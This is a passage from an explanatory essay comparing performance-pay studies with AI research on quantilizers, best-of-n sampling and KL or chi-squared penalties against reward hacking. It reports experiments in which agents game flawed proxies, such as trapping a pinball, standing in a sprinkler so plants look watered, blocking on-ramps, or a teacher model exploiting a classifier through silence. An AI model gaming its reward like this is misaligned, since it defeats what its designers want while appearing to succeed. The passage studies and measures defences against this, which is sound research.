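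A trial in India had a more favourable result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) tested bonuses based on improvements in pupils' test scores in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. The trial covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to a Marginal Revolution blog post on an early version of the paper, also titled *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009). After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language.

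Muralidharan and Sundararaman also found gains on both routine questions and questions that tested understanding, and in subjects that carried no bonus. Schools with bonuses did better than schools that received extra resources of similar value. J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, attributes the improvement to more effective instruction by the teachers who were present. As in Kenya, teacher attendance was not the main reason for it.

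The gains in other subjects may have occurred because teachers who prepared better for one lesson found the next one easier, or because pupils who read better learned more science. Either explanation would strengthen the case for paying for test scores.

Glewwe and colleagues read the Indian results less favourably. Some of the questions were multiple-choice, so exam technique could have raised scores even in subjects without a bonus. They also could not tell whether the Indian and Kenyan results differed because of the countries, the tests or the schemes. The size of the reward does not obviously explain the difference. The average Indian bonus was 3% of annual pay, and a winning Kenyan teacher's prize was worth roughly 2% to 4%, although fewer than half of the Kenyan schools won one.

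Results from richer countries are mixed too. Glewwe and colleagues describe a scheme in Kentucky that raised scores on the rewarded test by more than half a standard deviation but had much smaller effects on another test. In Virginia, some school districts served lunches with more calories on exam days.

### Which contracts firms choose

Firms' choices, such as those of the electronics manufacturers and fast-food chains described earlier, provide indirect evidence. Holmström and Milgrom add that a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage.

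Either distortion or insurance could explain why the electronics firms used salaried staff where sales were hard to measure, because poor measurement also makes a salesperson's commission depend more on luck. The contrast between fast-food franchisees and salaried managers is harder to explain by insurance, because luck should affect sales in much the same way at both kinds of outlet. Insurance could explain it only if franchisees were much more willing to bear risk than managers.

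Fehr and Schmidt cite a large study by Charles Brown that found incentive pay is less common in jobs with a variety of duties. W. Bentley MacLeod and Daniel Parent similarly found that workers on piece rates or commission tend to perform fewer tasks than those on salaries or hourly wages. The distortion explanation predicts this pattern directly, whereas the insurance formula does not include the number of tasks. These findings do not prove that the firms chose well, because they show which contracts the firms used, not what would have happened under others.

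### Rare and extreme harms

All these studies measure the direction and average size of the shift between tasks. They have little power to detect harms that are rare and very large. In Kenya, for instance, investigators caught teachers helping pupils to cheat at one of the 50 prize schools and none of the 50 comparison schools, a difference that could easily be chance. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt needed data from across Chicago's elementary schools to estimate that 4% to 5% of teachers there helped pupils to cheat, and that such cheating increased after the tests began to carry serious consequences.

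Even a careful experiment could easily miss much rarer harms. Suppose the bonus in the Chinese factories had raised the chance of a disastrous mistake from 1 in 100,000 working hours to 1 in 10,000. Hong and colleagues observed 812 hours under the bonus, so they would have had a 92% chance of seeing no such mistake. If each mistake did a million yuan of damage, the bonus would add 90 yuan an hour to expected harm, which is more than a worker's daily base pay in the session for which the paper gives wages. A 0.1-quantilizer could also make the mistake up to ten times as likely, but no more than that, whereas the factory data don't establish any such limit for a bonus.

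## What happens when learning systems are kept close to a base distribution?

Researchers can test a limit on optimisation more thoroughly in software than in a factory. They can build a task in which they know the true value of every outcome, hide that value from the agent, and train it on a flawed proxy. They can then compare the proxy score with the true score to see how much the agent raised its proxy score at the expense of what its designers wanted.

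### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three standard tasks for learning programs, after changing the reward in each.

| Task | Proxy | True value | Demonstrations | What an optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a car out of a valley | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper: control a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
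| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball |

The human players' demonstrations served as samples from the base distribution. To build a q-quantilizer, Carey ranked them by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy what the players did in those games. An imitator copied all the demonstrations. The optimiser was a program trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to seek a higher proxy score.

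In all three tasks, the optimiser did well on the proxy but badly on true value, and the quantilizers achieved more true value than the optimiser. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

The quantilizers did best in Hopper, even though the theory favors Video Pinball, the only one that meets the theorem's condition that true value never exceeds the proxy. Hopper probably went best because players whose robot leaned further forward also tended to play better, which made the top demonstrations better to copy. The amount of data may also matter. The top 1% was about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, which is very little to train a network on.

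Carey names two reasons why a learned quantilizer can lose the guarantee. One is that it has only a sample from γ. A program that replayed a random demonstration from the top fraction would still stay within the probability cap on average across all the samples a designer might have collected, because a rare action seldom gets into a sample. But the designer has only one sample. Suppose players make some terrible mistake once in 10,000 games, and one of the four pinball games that Carey's strictest quantilizer copies contains it. A program that replays those four games will make the mistake a quarter of the time.

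The other reason is that the network only approximates the demonstrations and may do things that no player did. In Hopper, for example, the networks predicted whether a player would push each joint forwards, backwards or not at all, and the program applied the average of the prediction. If half the players pushed forwards and half pushed backwards, the program would not push, although no player had done that. Taylor's theorem sets no limit on the harm from an action with zero probability under γ, so the good result in Hopper is not evidence for the guarantee.

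### States that report false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* tests a quantilizer whose proxy is accurate in most states and completely wrong in a few. The agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ and stays in the one it picks. Because it has no trusted base distribution, its guarantee depends on good states being common and states with a wrong proxy being rare.

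The simulation used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Between one and four "goal" tiles showed a reward of 0.9, which was also their true reward, and the rest had a true reward of 0.1. Each agent completed 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and soft-max adds randomness to its choice of moves.

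| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice among high-reward tiles (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

On average, the quantilizer usually did far better than the other agents, and it improved as good tiles became more common. But it settled on a single tile in each run, so it typically earned either almost 0.9 or almost nothing.

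The result for one goal tile at δ = 0.8 is odd because both thresholds should give the same average. They let in the same tiles, since no tile shows a reward between 0.1 and 0.9. The argument behind the guarantee also implies at least 0.4 here, but the agent earned 0.05. Like Carey's networks, the simulated agent evidently did not follow the rule the theorem describes.

Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by standing still. Sampling at random from high-scoring plans is a poor substitute, because many of those plans may get their reward from the same state with a false reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore define an agent that chooses among plans that earn reward in different states, favouring those that earn it in many. They prove a weaker bound for it but call the agent impractical, because it would have to evaluate every possible plan. They are more hopeful about the boat race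 mentioned earlier, where driving in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantilizer that gave up about a fifth of its score could probably choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models often use best-of-n sampling, a simple method similar to quantilization. The language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The base distribution is the language model's normal distribution of answers to that question.

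An answer can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under γ. So

P(a) ≤ n·γ(a)

This is the probability cap with n in place of 1/q, and the bound on harm follows in the same way. The expected harm from best-of-10 is at most ten times that of a single ordinary answer, whatever form the harm takes.

A quantilizer with the same cap scores higher than best-of-n. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) rank answers from 0 to 1 by the share of ordinary answers that score lower. All n draws fall below a rank u with probability uⁿ, so the best draw's average rank is n/(n + 1). In the earlier example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, best-of-10 averages about 91 and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 95. The quantilizer averages more because it multiplies the probability of every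 answer in the top tenth by ten, while best-of-10 does so only for the very top answers.

A program can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 100 answers and returning one of the best ten at random. By the same reasoning, its cap is still 10. Its average score is 94.6, but it needs ten times as much computation. This calculation and the next table are not from the papers. They extend the earlier example, in which the top 0.1% of actions each do 1,000 points of harm.

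| n | Expected score | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 9 | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 99 | 95 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 632 | −532 |

Net value peaks at n = 9, a little below the 85.9 that the best quantilizer achieves.

### More samples, worse answers

Experiments with language models show the same pattern. The usual starting point is a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which used one reward model as the true standard and a simpler one as the proxy. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, true reward rose and then fell in a roughly quadratic curve as optimisation moved the system away from its base model.

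Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the curve with two opposing effects. More draws make at least one good answer more likely. If the model is right one time in ten, ten draws contain no correct answer 35% of the time, and 40 draws only about 1.5% of the time, so further draws add little. More draws also give the reward model more chances to be wrong. If its root-mean-square error on ordinary answers is ε, the probability cap and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit its average error on the winning answer to √n·ε. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that limit is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100. At n = 400 it reaches 1, the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the error does grow at about this rate.

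The most recent measurements are in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on questions with known answers. When answers were chosen from n samples by reward model score alone, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. Accuracy also fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

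Under best-of-n, the winner's average true value changes direction at most once as n rises, provided that true value itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Designers could then raise n until quality started to fall and go back to the peak. Khalaf and colleagues state this theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails without the condition on true value. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The winner's average value is then 0.41 at n = 1, 0.63 at n = 3, 0.29 at n = 25, 0.94 at n = 500 and 0.01 at n = 50,000. A designer who stopped at the first peak would miss the better one, and a designer who tested up to 500 would have no warning of the later collapse.

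With the extra condition, the theorem allows four patterns for true value: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on the reward model as much as on n. In Huang and colleagues' tests, best-of-8,192 lowered a model's accuracy on GSM8K with the smallest of four reward models but raised it by 13% with the largest.

### Which limits work better?

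Huang and colleagues' remedy is to limit the chi-squared divergence from the base model. Their program draws many answers, estimates a cut-off score from them, and then accepts or rejects answers at random to follow the chi-squared rule described earlier, whose weights rise linearly above the cut-off. In best-of-n, n determines both the amount of search and how far the program can move from γ. In Huang and colleagues' method, a separate penalty weight controls the distance, so drawing more answers cannot push true value below a guaranteed level.

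Sampling can also take far fewer draws with a chi-squared limit than with a KL penalty. If the range of possible rewards is ten times the penalty weight, rejection sampling with the chi-squared limit needs on the order of ten draws, up to a logarithmic factor. With the KL penalty it can need more than 22,000, because the most favoured answers may be e¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution γ.

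The next table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws. The MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry, and MATH consists of advanced mathematics problems.

| Test | Best-of-n, smallest reward model | Chi-squared, smallest | Best-of-n, largest reward model | Chi-squared, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 | −0.7 | 16.2 | 21.1 |
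| MATH | 3.3 | 3.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The chi-squared limit prevented the loss on GSM8K, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favours the limit, because Huang and colleagues chose its best penalty weight but left n fixed at 8,192. Replacing the smallest reward model with the largest made a bigger difference than the limit did in every row. That agrees with Holmström and Milgrom's advice to look for a better measure before settling for weaker incentives.

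These tests can't measure how well each limit handles rare disasters. A wrong answer to a mathematics question loses one point, however strange it is, whereas a cap is most valuable when a few outputs could do enormous harm. The main experiments also leave out the plain quantilizer. The models that write the answers are small, mostly one to seven billion parameters, so stronger models may peak at quite different values of n.

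Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared limit too conservative because it restrains the program from favouring any unusual answer, including those that the reward model scores correctly. They leave the sampling unchanged and correct the scores instead. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score correctly, so the program subtracts a penalty from the answer's score.

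| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Each cell gives peak accuracy, then accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent. The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the program did best when it ignored the reward model's score and returned the most familiar-looking answer. The second network's measure of familiarity carried over surprisingly well to other subjects, even though the network had learned only from answers to GSM8K questions.

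### Tuning the weight on the proxy

Yu and colleagues also varied the weight of the reward model's score relative to the penalty, which is the closest of these experiments to adjusting an incentive slope. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 71.2% when the score had all the weight, 76.0% when it had 60%, 81.0% when it had 20%, and 79.8% when it had none. A heavily muted proxy thus did best, slightly better than no proxy.

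Muting the incentive worked here because the program's objective also included the penalty. Similarly, weakening a self-driving car's reward for speed helps only if the car is also rewarded for cooperation.

Khalaf and colleagues tune a similar weight in soft best-of-n. The program draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is the proxy score. At λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. This λ multiplies the score, so a larger value means stronger optimisation. It corresponds to the ratio b/λ in the earlier combined model. True value peaks at the λ where its covariance with the proxy's rank falls to zero among the answers the program returns. The combined model gave the same stopping rule for a designer who doesn't have to pay for effort.

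To find that point, designers need true scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a better reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. In one test, they made the proxy perfect except for the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Once n reached about 50, the tuned program got roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, sometimes on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Where the proxy disagreed with true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means sampling from the base model.

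The theories of quantilizers and muted contracts both predict a rise and then a fall, so the reason for the fall is more informative than the shape of the curve. In the gaming example from contract theory, surplus falls partly because the principal has to pay for wasted effort. These experiments involve no payment for the language model's effort and do not count the cost of computing, so the decline in accuracy comes entirely from worse answers, as in the quantilizer model.

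### Penalties during training

Unlike best-of-n, which only selects from a language model's output, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and developers usually restrain it with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with a chi-squared one in five tasks, each with a flawed proxy. In a traffic simulation the proxy was average speed, and an unrestrained program raised it by having its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In a pandemic simulation the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and in a simulation of diabetes care it emphasised the price of insulin over the patient's health. In a small garden, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared watered. In the fifth task, the proxy was a reward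 model used to train a chatbot.

The researchers also varied what the penalty applied to. It restricted either the agent's choices in each situation or how often each combination of situation and action occurred, labelled "visits" in the table. Higher numbers are better, and traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Base | KL, choices | χ², choices | KL, visits | χ², visits |
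|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −12.3 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Diabetes | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Garden | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Chatbot | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – | – |

Most programs improved on their base with a penalty, but every program ended up worse than its base without one. True value was therefore highest at an intermediate strength of optimisation. As before, varying the strength of the penalty is equivalent to varying an incentive slope.

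Whether the penalty applied to the system's choices or to the situations it visited often mattered more than the penalty's mathematical form. Restricting choices gave little or no improvement over the base in the pandemic and diabetes tasks, where small changes in behaviour build up over time. In the diabetes task, restricting visits recovered about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The best result in the pandemic task recovered only about a fifth. The two restrictions are the same for a chatbot, because it gives each answer in a single step.

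The chi-squared penalty usually did a little better than KL, though for the chatbot the difference between 16.9 and 16.8 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Its more useful advantage is that it worked well over a wider range of penalty strengths. The table shows each method at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could find because they knew the true reward. A designer who has only the proxy will often choose a different strength, and this does less damage if the method works well over a wide range.

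### When the base model is only a prediction

A tight penalty can still fail if the base model gives too much probability to things that people would not do. Cohen and colleagues showed this with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. They trained a program to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the teacher's base model, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

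The programs playing the teacher learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the teacher's KL divergence budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. When the language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose Mixtral's original teacher 85% of the time over one with a budget of 10 nats (the natural-logarithm unit for KL divergence), and 89% of the time over one with a budget of 20 nats.

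A KL budget of 10 is very permissive. It lets a program do with certainty something that the base model would do once in 22,026 conversations, because ln 22,026 is about 10. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of about ln n − 1, so it would need to choose from about 60,000 whole conversations to reach 10. By contrast, a 0.1-quantilizer that sampled whole conversations would choose the same behaviour at most once in about 2,200 conversations.

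Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student's worries with silence. The base model overestimates the probability of such behaviour because a careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation cannot rule out simple patterns. The program then selects those patterns. Developers can miss the problem if they track the average divergence per token. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower average, but empty replies were just as common as in shorter conversations when the budget was 10, and more common when it was 20.

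The experiment also shows how hard a penalty can be to tune. Cohen and colleagues first used the usual constant penalty per unit of divergence. Once the program found a very rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the program never learned anything. They then switched to a fixed limit on total divergence, which holds however large the reward is. A quantilizer's cap has the same advantage over a muted incentive.

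The proposed solution changes the base model. A cautious imitator would keep a set of plausible theories of how the trusted people behave, and give each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the true theory is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

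This extends to quantilizers. If the imitator never gives an action more than its true probability, a program that stays within 1/q times the imitator's probability also stays within 1/q times the true probability. Taylor's bound would then hold relative to the people themselves instead of a prediction of them. When the theories disagree so much that the imitator's probabilities add up to less than q, the program cannot fill its top slice and has to request help some of the time. Earlier work by Cohen and others proved that these requests become rare in the long run. Cohen and colleagues could not test the cautious imitator because nobody yet has a practical way to compute it.
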